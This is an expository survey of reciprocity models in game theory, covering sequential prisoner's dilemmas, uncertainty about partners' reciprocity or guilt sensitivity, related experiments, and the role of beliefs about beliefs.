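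In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is always a fairness equilibrium, because each player knows that the other has refused to help. Mutual cooperation can be one too, but only when the stakes are small. Rabin measures kindness as a fraction that does not grow with the payoffs, so a large enough gain from defecting outweighs it. If we multiply the payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 by a number *X*, his formulas make mutual cooperation an equilibrium only when *X* is at most one half. He also considered a case where one player is forced to cooperate, so the other has nothing to be grateful for and defects. By the same logic, an agent that wants to repay kindness would defect against a program that could only cooperate.

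### What goes wrong when players move in turn

Rabin wrote his model for games in which players choose their whole strategies at once, and said that applied work would need a sequential version. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger showed that in the sequential dilemma, Rabin's definition allows an equilibrium in which the first mover cooperates and the second mover plans to cooperate whatever the first mover does. The first mover could defect and get 3, but prefers to repay the second mover's generosity. Since the first mover never defects, the second mover loses nothing by planning to cooperate after a defection, and the equilibrium conditions don't rule that plan out.

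The plan makes little sense for an agent that wants to reciprocate. Defection leaves the second mover with at most 1, when cooperation would have given it at least 2, so it has no kindness to repay. Ruling the plan out requires the second mover both to choose its best reply after every possible move and to revise its belief about the first mover's kindness when it sees a defection. If it still believed the first mover was kind, cooperating might be its best reply even to a defection.

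Rabin's formulas also rule out an outcome that seems natural, in which the second mover answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. If the first mover is sure of this plan, it is choosing between 2 each and 1 each. Rabin sets the lower end of his kindness scale using only the options that are not worse for both players, which here leaves only 2 each. The first mover's cooperation therefore counts as neither kind nor unkind. The second mover has no kindness to repay, so it defects and gets 3 instead of 2.

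Rabin noticed this in a similar example, where one business partner can either dissolve the partnership or trust the other to share later profits. He thought trust and sharing were plausible there, and suggested that people may have a separate desire to reward trust. Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, argue that the result reflects something real about repaying kindness. They imagine a worker whose employer has paid a generous wage to get more effort. The worker says, "This isn't kindness; it is a sophisticated strategy for increasing profit", and does the minimum. An agent that cooperates because it calculates that its partner will probably reciprocate is in the employer's position.

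### Kindness, step by step

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's reference point is the midpoint between the highest and lowest material payoffs that agent *i* could give agent *j*, given what *i* believes about *j*'s strategy. This midpoint is *j*'s equitable payoff. They see no deep reason for choosing the midpoint, but they say it is simple and that another point between the two payoffs would not change the theory's general behavior.

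The calculation of the lowest payoff leaves out wasteful strategies. A strategy is wasteful if some alternative never gives anyone less, whatever the others do, and sometimes gives someone more. Without this rule, adding an option that reduces each agent's payoff by 1,000 would make an ordinary defection look generous.

Agent *i*'s kindness to *j* is the payoff that *i* expects to give *j*, minus the equitable payoff. It is positive if *i* means to give more than the equitable payoff and negative if *i* means to give less. Agent *j* can't observe this kindness because it depends on *i*'s beliefs, so *j* calculates a perceived kindness the same way, using its own guess about what *i* believes.

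Each agent then maximises

utility = material payoff + *Y* × (its own kindness) × (the kindness it perceives),

where *Y* is its reciprocity sensitivity. The product is positive when the two kindnesses have the same sign, so an agent gains by being kind to someone it thinks is kind and by being unkind to someone it thinks is unkind. With *Y* = 0, the agent is selfish.

After each move, the agents become certain that the player who made it chose it on purpose, and they keep their other beliefs. A second mover who was sure of cooperation and then sees a defection concludes that the first mover meant to defect. Kreps and Wilson treated surprising moves as slips, but the second mover here does not consider that possibility.

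In a sequential reciprocity equilibrium, each agent's move must maximise its utility at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches, given its beliefs at that point and its own strategy elsewhere. Each agent's initial beliefs about the others' strategies, and about what the others believe, must also be correct. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

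### Solving the sequential dilemma

If the first mover defects, the second mover also defects, whatever its sensitivity to reciprocity, because defecting gives it 1 instead of 0 and punishes an unkind act.

If the first mover cooperates, the second mover's motives conflict. The second mover can give the first mover 2 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. The midpoint is 1, so cooperating has a kindness of 1 and defecting has a kindness of −1.

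How kind was the first mover? Let *r* be the probability of cooperation that, in the second mover's view, the first mover expected in return. The first mover then expected to give the second mover 2*r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − *r*. By defecting, it would have given 1. The midpoint is (4 − *r*)/2, so the perceived kindness of its cooperation is

(3 − *r*) − (4 − *r*)/2 = 1 − *r*/2.

This falls from 1 to 1/2 as *r* rises from 0 to 1, because a first mover that expects to be exploited offers the second mover 3, while one sure of being repaid offers only 2.

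Cooperating therefore gives the second mover 2 + *Y*(1 − *r*/2), and defecting gives it 3 − *Y*(1 − *r*/2). Cooperating is better if *Y*(2 − *r*) > 1. In equilibrium *r* must equal the actual probability of cooperation, which leaves three cases:

- If *Y* is above 1, the second mover cooperates. The condition holds even at *r* = 1, when the first mover's kindness looks smallest.
- If *Y* is below 0.5, the second mover defects. The condition fails even at *r* = 0.
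- If *Y* is between 0.5 and 1, neither certain cooperation nor certain defection is an equilibrium. The second mover cooperates with probability (2*Y* − 1)/*Y*.

In the middle case, suppose a second mover has *Y* = 0.8. If it thinks the first mover expected it to cooperate, *Y*(2 − *r*) is 0.8, which is below 1, so it defects. If it thinks the first mover expected it to defect, the value is 1.6, so it cooperates. Either expectation would therefore be wrong. The second mover is indifferent when the probability of cooperation is 0.6/0.8 = 3/4. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger prefer to interpret this as a population in which three quarters of second movers cooperate, rather than as one agent choosing at random.

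A selfish first mover cooperates only if the second mover will cooperate with probability at least one half, as in the earlier example with a partner of unknown type. This probability exceeds one half when the second mover's sensitivity exceeds 2/3, so a selfish first mover cooperates with a partner whose sensitivity it knows to be above that threshold.

### How mutual distrust can survive

The model implies that two highly reciprocal agents cooperate less reliably than a reciprocal agent and a selfish one. If the second mover's sensitivity is above 1, it answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The first mover can give it a payoff of 2 or 1, so the first mover's kindness is 0.5 if it cooperates and −0.5 if it defects.

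The first mover also judges the second mover's kindness, which depends on the probability *c* with which it thinks the second mover expected it to cooperate. Given *c*, the second mover's strategy would give the first mover an expected payoff of 2*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + *c*. The first mover would get 3 − *c* if the second mover always cooperated and 1 − *c* if it always defected. The second mover's perceived kindness is 1 + *c* minus the midpoint of these two payoffs, 2 − *c*, which equals 2*c* − 1. This is 1 if the second mover is thought to have expected cooperation and −1 if it is thought to have expected defection.

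Suppose the first mover's sensitivity is 2. If it thinks the second mover expected cooperation, cooperating is worth 2 + 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 3 and defecting is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so it cooperates. If it thinks the second mover expected defection, cooperating is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so it defects, as the second mover expected. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and every belief is accurate in each. In a third equilibrium, the first mover cooperates with probability (*Y*₁ − 1)/(2*Y*₁), which is 1/4 here.

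The table gives the equilibria in which the first mover does not randomise. *Y*₁ is the first mover's sensitivity and *Y*₂ the second mover's.

| *Y*₂ | Second mover's reply to cooperation | First mover's equilibrium move |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Defects | Defects |
| 0.5 to 2/3 | Cooperates less than half the time | Defects |
| 2/3 to 1 | Cooperates more than half the time | Cooperates; can also defect if *Y*₁ > 3*Y*₂ − 2 |
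| Above 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates; can also defect if *Y*₁ > 1 |

In the distrustful equilibrium, the first mover knows that the second mover would return its cooperation. It defects anyway, because it resents that the second mover expects it to defect and plans to defect in response. This resentment is rather strange, since the second mover would defect only if the first mover did. A selfish first mover would not feel it and would cooperate. In this game, then, cooperation is possible because the second mover cares about reciprocity, but it can fail if the first mover does too.

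Longer games can remove the bad equilibrium. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger analyse a centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game or to stay in, which lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Selfish players end the game at the first move. If the game has an even number *M* of moves and the player who moves last has a sensitivity above 2/*M*, the only equilibrium is for both players to stay in throughout. This threshold falls from 0.5 with four moves to 0.1 with twenty, because in a longer game the other player has been kind more times by the last move. Even a wholly selfish player who moves last will stay in until its final move if the game is long enough and its partner is sufficiently reciprocal. Longer games also make cooperation easier in the reputation models, but here the players are certain of each other's types.

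### Doubts about the model

The thresholds of 0.5 and 1 depend on the units of the payoffs. Kindness is measured in the same units, so the product of two kindnesses grows with the square of the stakes. If every payoff doubled, both thresholds would halve. Reciprocity therefore matters more as the stakes rise in this model, and less in Rabin's. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger point out that taking a square root of the product would remove the dependence on units but make the analysis much harder.

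Isoni and Sugden raise a deeper objection to the way the model makes trust count as kind. Rabin judges whether an option is wasteful by what the first mover expects to happen, while Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger judge it by everything the second mover might do. By their standard, defecting is not wasteful, because it would protect the first mover against a partner who exploits cooperation. The midpoint therefore falls to 1.5, and cooperating has a kindness of 0.5 even when the first mover is sure of being rewarded. Isoni and Sugden find no convincing psychological reason for this change. They would instead explain trust by a motive they call reciprocal cooperation, which is a willingness to play one's part in a mutually beneficial practice as long as others play theirs. An agent with that motive could return cooperation without having to judge whether its partner had been generous or had simply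 expected to gain.

The equilibrium can also involve agents whose preferences change as they play. In an example from Penta (2008), *Perfect Sequential Reciprocity and Dynamic Consistency*, player 1 ends a game immediately for a payoff of 0, although continuing could earn it 2. Player 1 knows that if it continued, it would see player 2's next move as unkind and would punish player 2, lowering its own payoff. At the start, it sees the same planned move as neutral, because player 2 does not expect to have a turn, and it would like to commit to not punishing. Penta attributes the problem to the treatment of beliefs, not to reciprocity itself. His remedy resembles Kreps and Wilson's, since it keeps only equilibria that are the limit of ones in which every move has some small probability. The remedy would not eliminate mutual distrust in the sequential dilemma, because both agents there strictly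 prefer what they are doing, and a tiny chance of other moves would not change their choices.

### Caring about what the other agent is like

In Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, agents care whether their partner is a nice person, and not what it intended by a particular move. Each agent has an altruism coefficient *a* between −1 and 1, which is its private type. It values another agent's payoff at

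(*a* + *λa′*)/(1 + *λ*)

times its own, where *a′* is the other agent's coefficient and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how much the other's character matters. With *λ* = 0, the agent is equally generous or spiteful to everyone. With a higher *λ*, it treats altruists better than it treats spiteful agents. Payoffs depend only on types and outcomes, so this is a game of the kind Harsanyi described, and Levine could solve it for ordinary sequential equilibria.

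He estimated the coefficients from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Fixed attitudes could not explain the results. To explain how often people rejected proposals, the middle group had to value a proposer's income at −3/7 of their own. But proposers with that attitude would have demanded $7, and the middle group demanded $6. The model fitted the data with *λ* = 0.45. A large demand is then a sign that the proposer is spiteful, which makes people readier to reject it, so the model can explain the rejections without assuming that people are as spiteful themselves.

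Levine estimated that 20 percent of people had an altruism coefficient of −0.9, 52 percent had −0.22, and 28 percent had 0.29. He took the 0.29 from the final move of a centipede experiment, and his model then predicted the experiment's earlier moves well. Players' choices cost them about 1.5 cents per game compared with the best choice under his model, and about 14.5 cents under the assumption that everyone is selfish. His estimates also imply that nearly three quarters of people would pay something to reduce an average stranger's income.

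In the sequential dilemma, cooperating lowers the second mover's payoff by 1 and raises the first mover's by 2, whatever the first mover did. An agent like Levine's therefore cooperates if it gives the other's payoff more than half the weight it gives its own. It can respond differently to cooperation and defection only because the move reveals something about the first mover's type. If it already knew that type, it would respond to both moves in the same way, whereas Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's second mover would still respond to them differently. Levine's agents have less to work out, since they need to know only their partner's type. A partner's expectations matter to them as evidence of its type, or because they affect what it will do next.

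Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher proposed another model in 2006. According to *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games* (Dhaene and Bouckaert, 2007), its agents respond to perceived intentions but also care how payoffs are distributed, and they do not revise their initial beliefs as they play. Isoni and Sugden found that Falk and Fischbacher's model has much the same difficulty with trust as Rabin's.

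### Measuring beliefs about beliefs

Dhaene and Bouckaert tested Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory by asking people for their first-order and second-order beliefs. At the University of Antwerp, 132 students played a sequential prisoner's dilemma once, in anonymous pairs. Mutual cooperation paid €6 each and mutual defection €2 each. If only one student defected, that student got €8 and the other got nothing.

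Before playing, first movers estimated how many second movers would return cooperation and how many would answer defection with defection. They also estimated second movers' average guess of how many first movers would cooperate. Second movers guessed how many first movers would cooperate and estimated first movers' average answers to the first two questions. Each answer within five percentage points of the truth earned €3. Second movers learned what their partners had done only after giving their answers.

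The researchers didn't know how sensitive any student was to reciprocity, but the theory still makes a testable prediction. If a student's beliefs imply that one move is better both for their material payoff and for reciprocating, they should choose it however sensitive they are to reciprocity. If the two motives conflict, either move fits the theory.

Of the 66 first movers, 52 (79 percent) behaved as the theory allows. Material self-interest alone explained 46 of these choices, and adding reciprocity explained six more. All 13 students whose motives conflicted passed the test, but it was easy for them to pass. Among the other 53, whose motives agreed, 39 made the predicted move. Twelve of the remaining 14 cooperated even though they expected to lose money by doing so and their beliefs implied that their partner was unkind. Dhaene and Bouckaert suggest that they may have acted out of hope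 or a wish to avoid guilt.

All of the second movers behaved as the theory allows, but this is weak evidence for the theory because it allows either reply to cooperation. Defecting earns more, and cooperating returns the kindness. Ten of the 27 second movers who met cooperation returned it. All 39 who met defection defected, as selfish people would also have done. Together, these results are still evidence against simple generosity. Cooperating cost a second mover €2 and gave the partner €6 in either case, so people who were simply generous should sometimes have cooperated after a defection too. Levine's estimates do not fit well either. To return cooperation here, an agent would have to value its partner's payoff at least a third as much as its own, and the weight for his most altruistic group is only 0.29.

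The same researchers ran a small ultimatum game with 172 students at the University of Leuven. First movers offered either an even split of €5 each, or €7 for themselves and €3 for the other player. If the other player rejected the offer, both got nothing. The table compares what people did in the two experiments with their average beliefs.

| | Actual rate | Average first-order belief | Average second-order belief |
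|---|---|---|---|
| **Sequential dilemma** | | | |
| First mover cooperates | 41% | 35% | 44% |
| Second mover returns cooperation | 37% | 28% | 30% |
| Second mover answers defection with defection | 100% | 84% | 88% |
| **Ultimatum game** | | | |
| First mover offers an equal split | 45% | 33% | 47% |
| Second mover accepts an equal split | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Second mover rejects an unequal split | 9% | 34% | 18% |

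In the dilemma, average beliefs were close to the truth at both levels. The differences were not statistically significant once the researchers set aside the actual rate of 100 percent, which their bonus rule gave students no reason to report. But individual beliefs varied widely, and the equilibrium requires each agent to be right about its own partner. Dhaene and Bouckaert didn't expect strangers in a single game to be, so they tested only whether average behavior could be an equilibrium. It could, if the first movers' sensitivity had exactly the value that made them indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The researchers were free to pick that value, so this is a fairly lenient test.

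In the ultimatum game, even average behavior was not an equilibrium. Second movers rejected only 4 of 44 unequal offers, so an unequal offer was better for the first mover on both material and reciprocity grounds. Yet 45 percent of first movers offered an equal split, partly because of a mistaken first-order belief that about a third of unequal offers would be rejected. Given their average beliefs, an equal split paid very slightly more. But 19 of the 88 first movers offered an equal split even though their own beliefs favored an unequal one on both material and reciprocity grounds, which suggests that they also cared about equality for its own sake.

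The theory assumes that players have correct beliefs and know each other's sensitivity to reciprocity, but the students had no way of knowing how much their anonymous partners cared about it.

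## What happens when nobody knows how reciprocal the others are?

*Reciprocity with Uncertainty About Others* (Sohn and Wu, 2021) extends Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory to players whose reciprocity sensitivity is private. Each player knows their own sensitivity, and the distribution that the other's comes from is common knowledge.

In this model, a player's strategy specifies what each of its types would do. In equilibrium, players' first-order and second-order beliefs about strategies must be correct, and their beliefs about types must be consistent in Kreps and Wilson's sense. When a player sees a move, it judges the move's kindness as if every type of the other player would have made it on purpose. But it updates its beliefs about the other's type from the original strategies, in which different types may act differently, because a move that every type would make reveals nothing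 about type.

A player judges its own kindness by what its actual type does, but judges its partner's kindness by the effect on its own expected payoff, averaged over all the types the player could have been. Sohn and Wu explain why with an example in which Ann and Bob want to meet. Ann would choose one venue if she were any of 99 types and the other if she were the hundredth. If Bob goes to the likely venue and Ann turns out to be the hundredth type, he has still done the best he could for her, and she shouldn't resent him.

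### The second mover's threshold

Suppose the second mover in the sequential dilemma is reciprocal with probability *p*, with a reciprocity sensitivity of *Y*, and selfish otherwise. If only the reciprocal type returns cooperation, the first mover expects cooperation in return with probability *p*. By the earlier calculation, the first mover's cooperation then has a perceived kindness of 1 − *p*/2.

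The second mover's own kindness is still 1 or −1, so the reciprocal type returns cooperation if

2 + *Y*(1 − *p*/2) ≥ 3 − *Y*(1 − *p*/2), which is the same as *Y* ≥ 1/(2 − *p*).

This threshold is 0.67 when *p* is 0.5, 0.91 when *p* is 0.9, and 1 when the first mover knows that its partner is reciprocal (*p* = 1). Uncertainty lowers the threshold because a first mover that risked exploitation looks kinder than one that was sure its partner would reciprocate. The reciprocal type's gratitude is a little odd, though. The first mover's gift looks larger because the partner might have taken 3, but only a selfish partner would have done so.

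### When the first mover cooperates

As before, a selfish first mover cooperates if *p* is at least one half and the reciprocal type's sensitivity is above the threshold. Sohn and Wu show that there is then an equilibrium in which a reciprocal first mover cooperates too.

If *p* is below one half, a selfish first mover defects. Whether a reciprocal one is more willing to take the risk depends on how kind it thinks the second mover is. Let *q* be the probability, across both of its types, that the first mover cooperates. The second mover's strategy then gives the first mover an expected payoff of 2*pq* + (1 − *q*). A second mover that always cooperated would give it 3 − *q*, and one that always defected would give it 1 − *q*. Subtracting the midpoint of these two payoffs, 2 − *q*, from the expected payoff gives the second mover's perceived kindness, 2*pq* − 1.

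When *p* is below one half, meaning the second mover is probably selfish, this is negative for every *q*. The first mover expects to lose by cooperating and also regards its partner as unkind, so it defects however much it cares about reciprocity.

Sohn and Wu, however, report in a working paper that if the first mover is reciprocal with a probability *p*₁ above one half, its reciprocal type can cooperate with a probably selfish partner, provided its sensitivity is at least (1 − 2*p*)/((2*p*₁ − 1)(2 − *p*)). That condition comes from an error in a footnote, which gives the first mover's expected payoff as 2*p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁), as if the second mover always returned cooperation. By the paper's definitions, the payoff is 2*p*₁*p* + (1 − *p*₁), and the perceived kindness is 2*p*₁*p* − 1 instead of 2*p*₁ − 1. With *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.4, the paper's condition requires a sensitivity of 0.16, but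 the second mover's perceived kindness is −0.28, so no sensitivity is high enough for the first mover to cooperate.

Even when the partner is probably reciprocal, there can be equilibria besides the one in which every first mover cooperates, because mutual distrust can arise here as it can between known types. Suppose *p* is 0.6, half of first movers are selfish, and the other half have a sensitivity of 1. If second movers expect only the selfish half to cooperate, *q* is 0.5 and their perceived kindness is −0.4. A reciprocal first mover then gets a utility of 0.92 from cooperating and 1.28 from defecting, so it defects, while the selfish ones cooperate because that gives them 1.2 instead of 1.

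Some of Dhaene and Bouckaert's first movers cooperated when the theory predicted they wouldn't. A simpler kind of reciprocal preference could explain such choices. Holdahl and Wu (2023), in *Institutional Screening and the Sustainability of Conditional Cooperation*, give conditional cooperators a fixed bonus α whenever both players cooperate. With the payoffs used here, α must be above 1 for a second mover to return cooperation. As a first mover, the same agent expects (2 + α)*p* from cooperating, so it cooperates if *p* is at least 1/(2 + α), which is always less than one third. It takes the risk because it values mutual cooperation and doesn't resent the partner for probably being selfish. Two agents that behave identically as second movers can therefore behave very differently as first movers.

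### Known and unknown types in the sequential game

Sohn and Wu compare a society of acquaintances, who know each other's types before they play, with a society of strangers, who know only the distribution of types. In the journal version of their paper, *Reciprocity with uncertainty about others* (2022), they conclude that uncertainty can strengthen or weaken reciprocal behavior.

Uncertainty can increase cooperation in the sequential dilemma. Suppose the first mover is selfish, 60 percent of second movers have a sensitivity of 0.8, and the rest are selfish. Among acquaintances, the first mover defects against a selfish partner and cooperates with a reciprocal one, who returns cooperation three quarters of the time, as calculated earlier for this sensitivity. Both players therefore cooperate in 45 percent of pairs. Among strangers, the reciprocal type's threshold is 1/1.4 = 0.71, which is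 below its sensitivity of 0.8, so it always returns cooperation. The first mover expects 1.2 from cooperating, so it always cooperates, and both players cooperate in 60 percent of pairs.

This improvement leaves the first mover worse off. Its average falls from 1.3 among acquaintances to 1.2 among strangers, because selfish partners exploit it 40 percent of the time. The second mover's average rises from 1.75 to 2.4. If reciprocal second movers had a sensitivity above 1, they would return cooperation in both societies, so uncertainty would expose the first mover to exploitation without adding any mutual cooperation.

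Information is more valuable when reciprocal partners are in the minority. If they make up 40 percent of second movers and have a sensitivity of 1.2, both players cooperate in 40 percent of acquainted pairs, but strangers never cooperate.

Hidden types can also change the mix of types in the population. In Holdahl and Wu's model, each type multiplies according to its material payoff. If agents can see each other's types, conditional cooperators take over, because they cooperate with each other and avoid being exploited. If types are hidden, selfish agents do better whenever conditional cooperators are willing to cooperate first. The share of conditional cooperators then falls until it is below 1/(2 + α), when they stop cooperating as first movers and both types earn the same. A stronger taste for cooperation makes the share fall further, because conditional cooperators keep cooperating first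 at lower shares.

### Moving at the same time

In the simultaneous dilemma, uncertainty about the partner's type can eliminate cooperation. With the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, a player always earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Cooperating has a kindness of 1 and defecting has a kindness of −1. If the partner cooperates with probability *q*, its perceived kindness is 2*q* − 1, so a player cooperates if its sensitivity is at least 1/(2(2*q* − 1)).

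Sohn and Wu spread sensitivities evenly between 0.45 and 0.95. Two acquaintances can both cooperate if each has a sensitivity of at least 0.5, which is true of 90 percent of players and 81 percent of pairs. Strangers can't sustain any cooperation. A player knows that at least 10 percent of strangers will defect, which raises its threshold to 0.625. But 35 percent of players are below 0.625, and a 35 percent chance of defection raises the threshold to 1.67, which is higher than any player's sensitivity.

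The initial doubt can be much smaller. If sensitivities run from 0.495 to 0.995, only 1 percent of players are below 0.5, and 98 percent of acquainted pairs can cooperate. Among strangers, the same reasoning reduces the share willing to cooperate from 99 percent to 97, 93, 81 and 40 percent, and then to zero. Cooperation collapses because many players have sensitivities close to the threshold, so each small rise in the threshold removes many cooperators. If sensitivities instead run from 0.45 to 2.45, 89 percent of pairs of strangers still cooperate, compared with 95 percent of acquainted pairs.

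In this game, a player chooses before seeing any kindness from its partner, and the chance that the partner is selfish makes the partner seem less kind. In the sequential game, the second mover has already seen the first mover cooperate but is unsure what the first mover expected in return.

Sohn and Wu compare the equilibria with the most mutual cooperation in each society. They prove that in the simultaneous dilemma, whatever the distribution of types, acquaintances do at least as well as strangers if cooperating benefits a cooperating partner at least as much as a defecting one. The payoffs used here meet this condition, because cooperating raises a cooperating partner's payoff from 0 to 2 and a defecting partner's from 1 to 3, a gain of 2 in both cases.

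Strangers can cooperate more than acquainted players when cooperating benefits a defector more than it benefits a cooperator. In one of Sohn and Wu's examples, mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 0.1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 9.9 while the cooperator gets 0. Sensitivities are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.6. By their rounded figures, 64 percent of acquainted pairs cooperate and 67 percent of strangers do. A partner who may defect seems less kind, but also stands to gain more from the player's cooperation, and the second effect is stronger here.

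Ignorance can help much more with three players. In another of Sohn and Wu's games, each player has 20 tokens, and every token contributed to a common pool pays half a token to each player. Suppose each player is reciprocal with probability 0.9 and otherwise selfish. Among acquaintances, reciprocal types contribute only if all three players are reciprocal, because one selfish player's unkindness cancels out the other contributor's kindness. The expected total contribution is about 44 tokens. Among strangers, reciprocal types with a sensitivity of at least 0.125 contribute everything whatever the others' types, and the expected total is 54.

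### An investment that reveals the investor's type

In these dilemmas, players may learn little about a type before they have to act on it. In Sohn and Wu's investment game, by contrast, an early move can reveal a type completely. An investor can keep its money, which gives it 3 and an entrepreneur 0, or invest it. If it invests, the entrepreneur can share the proceeds, for 2 each, or grab them. The investor can respond to a grab by accepting it, which leaves the investor with 0 and the entrepreneur with 4, or by punishing the entrepreneur, which leaves them with −1 and 0. The entrepreneur is selfish, and the investor is reciprocal with probability *p* and otherwise selfish.

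A selfish investor always keeps its money, because 3 is the most it can get. Only a reciprocal investor would invest, so investing proves that the investor is reciprocal and would pay to punish the entrepreneur for grabbing. If *p* were 0.3 and the entrepreneur knew nothing more, it would expect 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from grabbing and would prefer that to sharing. After seeing the investment, it expects to be punished if it grabs, so it shares. In the reputation models, a selfish agent could profit from imitating a reciprocal one, but here imitation costs more than it could bring in.

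A reciprocal investor will punish if its sensitivity is at least 1/6. To invest, it needs a sensitivity of at least 1/(3*p*), which is 1/3 when everyone knows it is reciprocal, 2/3 when *p* is 0.5, and 1.11 when *p* is 0.3. This threshold rises as *p* falls because the investor judges the entrepreneur's kindness by its effect on all the types the investor might have been. Sharing does nothing for a selfish type that keeps its money, so the more likely that type is, the less kind the entrepreneur seems. If the investor counted only the benefit to its actual type, the threshold would stay at 1/3.

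### Unknown sensitivity to guilt

An agent may also return cooperation because it would feel guilty about disappointing its partner. *Incomplete Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game* (Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni, 2014) studies this motive when players don't know how strong it is in others. The first mover can stay out, which gives each player 1, or trust the second mover. The second mover can then share, which gives each player 2, or keep everything, which gives it 4 and the first mover 0. If the first mover expected sharing with probability *a* and gets nothing, its disappointment is 2*a*. The second mover loses *G* times this amount, where *G* is its sensitivity to guilt. It shares if *G* times its estimate of *a* is above 1.

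If everyone knows that the first mover is selfish, it trusts only if it thinks the second mover is at least as likely to share as not. The second mover can therefore infer from its trust that *a* is at least one half. Any second mover with *G* above 2 then shares, and any with *G* below 1 keeps the money. Only those in between need a more precise second-order belief. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody trusts, because second movers would take unexpected trust for a mistake and keep the money.

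If first movers can feel guilt too, trust is harder to interpret. Attanasi and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which every second mover keeps the money and guilt-prone first movers trust them anyway. These first movers know they will get nothing, but they don't want to disappoint a partner who was hoping for 4.

*Actions, beliefs and feelings* (Attanasi and Nagel, 2008) shows that guilt and reciprocity respond to expectations in opposite ways in a similar trust game. The more strongly the first mover expected sharing, the worse a guilt-prone second mover would feel about keeping the money, but the less kind the trust looks to a reciprocal one. The same contrast appears in the sequential dilemma when the second mover has the motive with probability *p* and is selfish otherwise. A guilt-prone type returns cooperation if its sensitivity is at least 1/(2*p*), which falls as *p* rises, while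 the threshold for a reciprocal type is 1/(2 − *p*), which rises with *p*.

| Probability that the second mover has the motive | Reciprocity threshold | Guilt threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 1 (known type) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The two sensitivities measure different things, so only the direction of change within each column is meaningful. A reciprocal second mover becomes harder to satisfy when its type is revealed, whereas a guilt-prone one becomes more willing to cooperate.

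*Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game* (Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of revealing types with 320 participants. In a questionnaire, some second movers stated how much of €4 they would give back if the first mover had put the chance of their sharing at 0 percent, 10 percent, and so on up to 100 percent. In half of the 160 pairs, the first mover saw the answers before the two played. Answers that the first mover would see did not differ significantly from answers that stayed private, so there was little sign that second movers were trying to look more generous.

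Guilt was the most common motive. When first movers saw second movers' answers, pairs with a strongly guilt-prone second mover showed more trust and sharing. These second movers cooperated less when their answers stayed private. The guilt model predicts both results. A population of mostly reciprocal second movers might have responded the other way, so whether revealing types helps depends on why agents cooperate.

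### What the players still have to know

Sohn and Wu's players don't know each other's types, but they do know a lot. The true distribution of types is common knowledge. Each player knows its own sensitivity exactly and knows the formula by which others judge kindness. Types are independent, so a player can't infer anything about its partner's type from its own. In equilibrium, players also correctly predict what each type will do and what others believe each type will do.

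Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni relax the first of these assumptions. If players knew the true distribution of types and met at random, they would all have the same beliefs about their partners, but experiments find that people's beliefs vary widely. Their model therefore lets different players assign different probabilities to the same types, and these need not match the true frequencies. But the set of possible types, including what each type believes, is still common knowledge, and players correctly predict what each type would do. The researchers use equilibrium to describe consistent reasoning about a partner of unknown type. They don't claim that people learn to make such predictions, since subjects in most of these experiments play only once or a few times.

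## How accurate must beliefs about other agents' beliefs be?

The models described so far can require three things of agents' beliefs. Agents may have to predict each other's strategies correctly, meaning what each type of partner would do in each situation. They may have to share a prior, so that all start with the same probabilities for the possible types. And they may need common knowledge of something, such as the payoffs or the odds of each type.

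An agent can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. The players in the guilt model correctly predict what each type will do but don't have to share a prior. Two agents with the same prior can still mispredict each other if the game has several equilibria and each agent expects a different one. The table shows what the main results require.

| Result | Correct predictions of strategies | Shared prior | Common knowledge |
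|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish first mover cooperates in a single round | Only an estimate on the right side of its threshold | No | No |
| Selfish agents cooperate to protect a reputation | Yes | In the basic model | The partner's selfishness must not be common knowledge |
| Reciprocal agents of known sensitivity cooperate | Yes, and correct second-order beliefs | No, as types are known | Of payoffs and sensitivities |
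| Reciprocal agents of unknown sensitivity cooperate | Yes, and correct second-order beliefs | Yes | Of the prior |
| Guilt-prone agents of unknown sensitivity cooperate | Yes | No | Of the set of possible types |
| Selfish agents of unknown patience cooperate in an endless game | Yes | No | High enough confidence at every level will do |

The shared prior is the easiest of these to give up. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, points out that his results about games hold without one. A shared prior matters more for what agents can learn from a disagreement. Suppose two agents share a prior, and each is at least 95 percent sure of the probabilities they both give to some event, at least 95 percent sure that both are this sure, and so on. By Morris's bound, those probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. If they differ by more and the agents are still this sure of them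 at every level, the agents must have started from different priors.

### An error about what the partner expected

In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, a wrong second-order belief can end cooperation by itself. Suppose the first mover in the sequential dilemma has cooperated, and let *r* be the probability of cooperation that the second mover thinks it expected in return. By the earlier kindness formulas, a second mover with reciprocity sensitivity *Y* is willing to return cooperation if

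*Y*(2 − *r*) ≥ 1, which is the same as *r* ≤ 2 − 1/*Y*.

With a sensitivity of 0.8, the second mover returns cooperation only if *r* is at most 0.75.

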